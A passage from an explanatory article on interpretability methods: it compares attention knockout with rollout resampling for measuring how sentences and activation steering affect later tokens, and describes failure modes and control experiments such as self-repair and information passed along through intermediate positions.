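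The two methods should disagree somewhat because they measure different things. The knockout keeps the text fixed and mostly measures how later tokens use a sentence directly. The rollouts also measure how the sentence affects later tokens by changing the text in between. If a sentence proposes a method and the next ten carry it out, replacing the proposal can change the whole solution. Blocking attention from the last few sentences to the proposal may do little, because the sentences in between already contain the intermediate results. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that this difference also explains why the methods agree more for nearby sentences.

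In one solution, the knockout did reveal connections that make sense. The model had to work out how many binary digits a number has, and first suggested 20. It decided to check this, calculated 19 by another method, noticed the discrepancy and eventually explained it. Blocking attention to the sentence where the model decided to check had an unusually strong effect on the sentence where it noticed the discrepancy, about 30 sentences later, and on the one where it explained the discrepancy.

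For steering, the correlation of 0.20 is a reason not to replace rollouts with knockout. Knocking out attention to the steered positions may have little effect on later tokens even when the opening words still determine the answer through the text route.

The method of averaging also affects the result. If a sentence has one token with a KL of 4 nats and nine with 0.001, the ordinary mean is 0.40 nats, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.002 nats. Averaging the logarithms stops a few extreme tokens from dominating, but it would also hide a single decisive word, such as a "However" that ends a helpful answer. An investigator looking for such a word should also report the highest KL in each sentence.

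### Failure modes and their controls

**Blocking also hides the words.** If positions 41 to 44 contain "Sorry, I can't", a knockout hides those words from later tokens along with any trace of the vector. Suppose blocking these positions changes a later prediction by 0.80 nats in the steered run and 0.75 nats in the unsteered run. Most of the change in the steered run then comes from losing the words rather than the altered states. The four-step procedure therefore blocks attention in both replays and compares them.

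Even then, the model may behave differently without its opening words. It might become so certain of the next token that the vector can no longer shift the prediction much. The KL would then fall even if the blocked path didn't carry the effect. Restoring clean keys and values avoids this problem because later tokens can still attend to the opening words. If knockout and restoration disagree, the restoration result is usually more trustworthy.

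**Blocking attention produces unfamiliar hidden states.** When a head can't attend to some positions, its remaining attention weights grow because they still have to sum to one. If the blocked positions had 6.5% of the attention, the other weights would grow by about 7%, which is probably harmless. If they included an attention sink with 60%, the other weights would become two and a half times as large. The predictions might then change simply because such states never occurred in training. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their experiment.

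The matching control blocks the same number of unsteered positions, with similar attention mass, in the same layers. If this changes the KL between the steered and unsteered replays as much as blocking the steered positions does, the result isn't specific to steering. In a similar control, Khan and colleagues found that blocking attention to the question, the text or the other options had no effect in the layers where blocking attention to the names mattered. Accuracy on questions with the original names stayed at 90% when they blocked attention to the names, so the knockout hadn't broken the model.

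**Other parts of the model may compensate.** A small change after a knockout can mean that the blocked heads do little, or that later layers make up for their loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases where removing one attention layer's output led another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual heads in Pythia-1B, a small language model, on a million tokens. It found compensation for many heads in later layers, but it was generally incomplete, so removing a head still changed the output slightly.

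To detect this, the investigator can compare a head's direct contribution to a token's logit with the change in that logit after removing the contribution. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "However", but removing that contribution lowers the logit by only 0.8. The rest of the model has compensated for the other 1.2. Blocking many heads or a whole window of layers at once leaves fewer components that can compensate.

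Single-head tests can also miss an effect that is spread across many heads. Khan and colleagues found that removing any one head lowered the share of answers that followed the name by at most 8.8 percentage points, while the four-layer knockout lowered it by about 51 points.

Choosing heads by attention mass doesn't solve this problem. In Laya, layers with more attention mass tended to matter more under knockout, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but the correlation across heads was 0.01. These results come from one model, which reads text in both directions and doesn't generate any, so they may not hold for ordinary language models. They are still a good reason to test heads by intervention before saying which ones carry an effect.

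**Other positions may already hold the information.** If the investigator blocks attention only from position 60 onwards, positions 45 to 59 can still pick up the effect and pass it on. Geva and colleagues found that GPT models collect information about a subject at its last token before the final position uses it. Blocking attention only to the subject's first token could therefore make that token look unimportant.

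If later tokens can't attend to a steered position in layer 20, they may still get much the same information from it in layer 21. For this reason, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) blocked attention in two layers at once. The control is to vary both the layers and the positions that are blocked. If the KL at position 100 stays high when only that position is blocked from attending to the steered positions, but falls to zero when every position from 45 onwards is blocked, the effect can reach position 100 through the tokens in between. Extending the block backwards from position 100, a few tokens at a time, shows which of these tokens pass the effect on.
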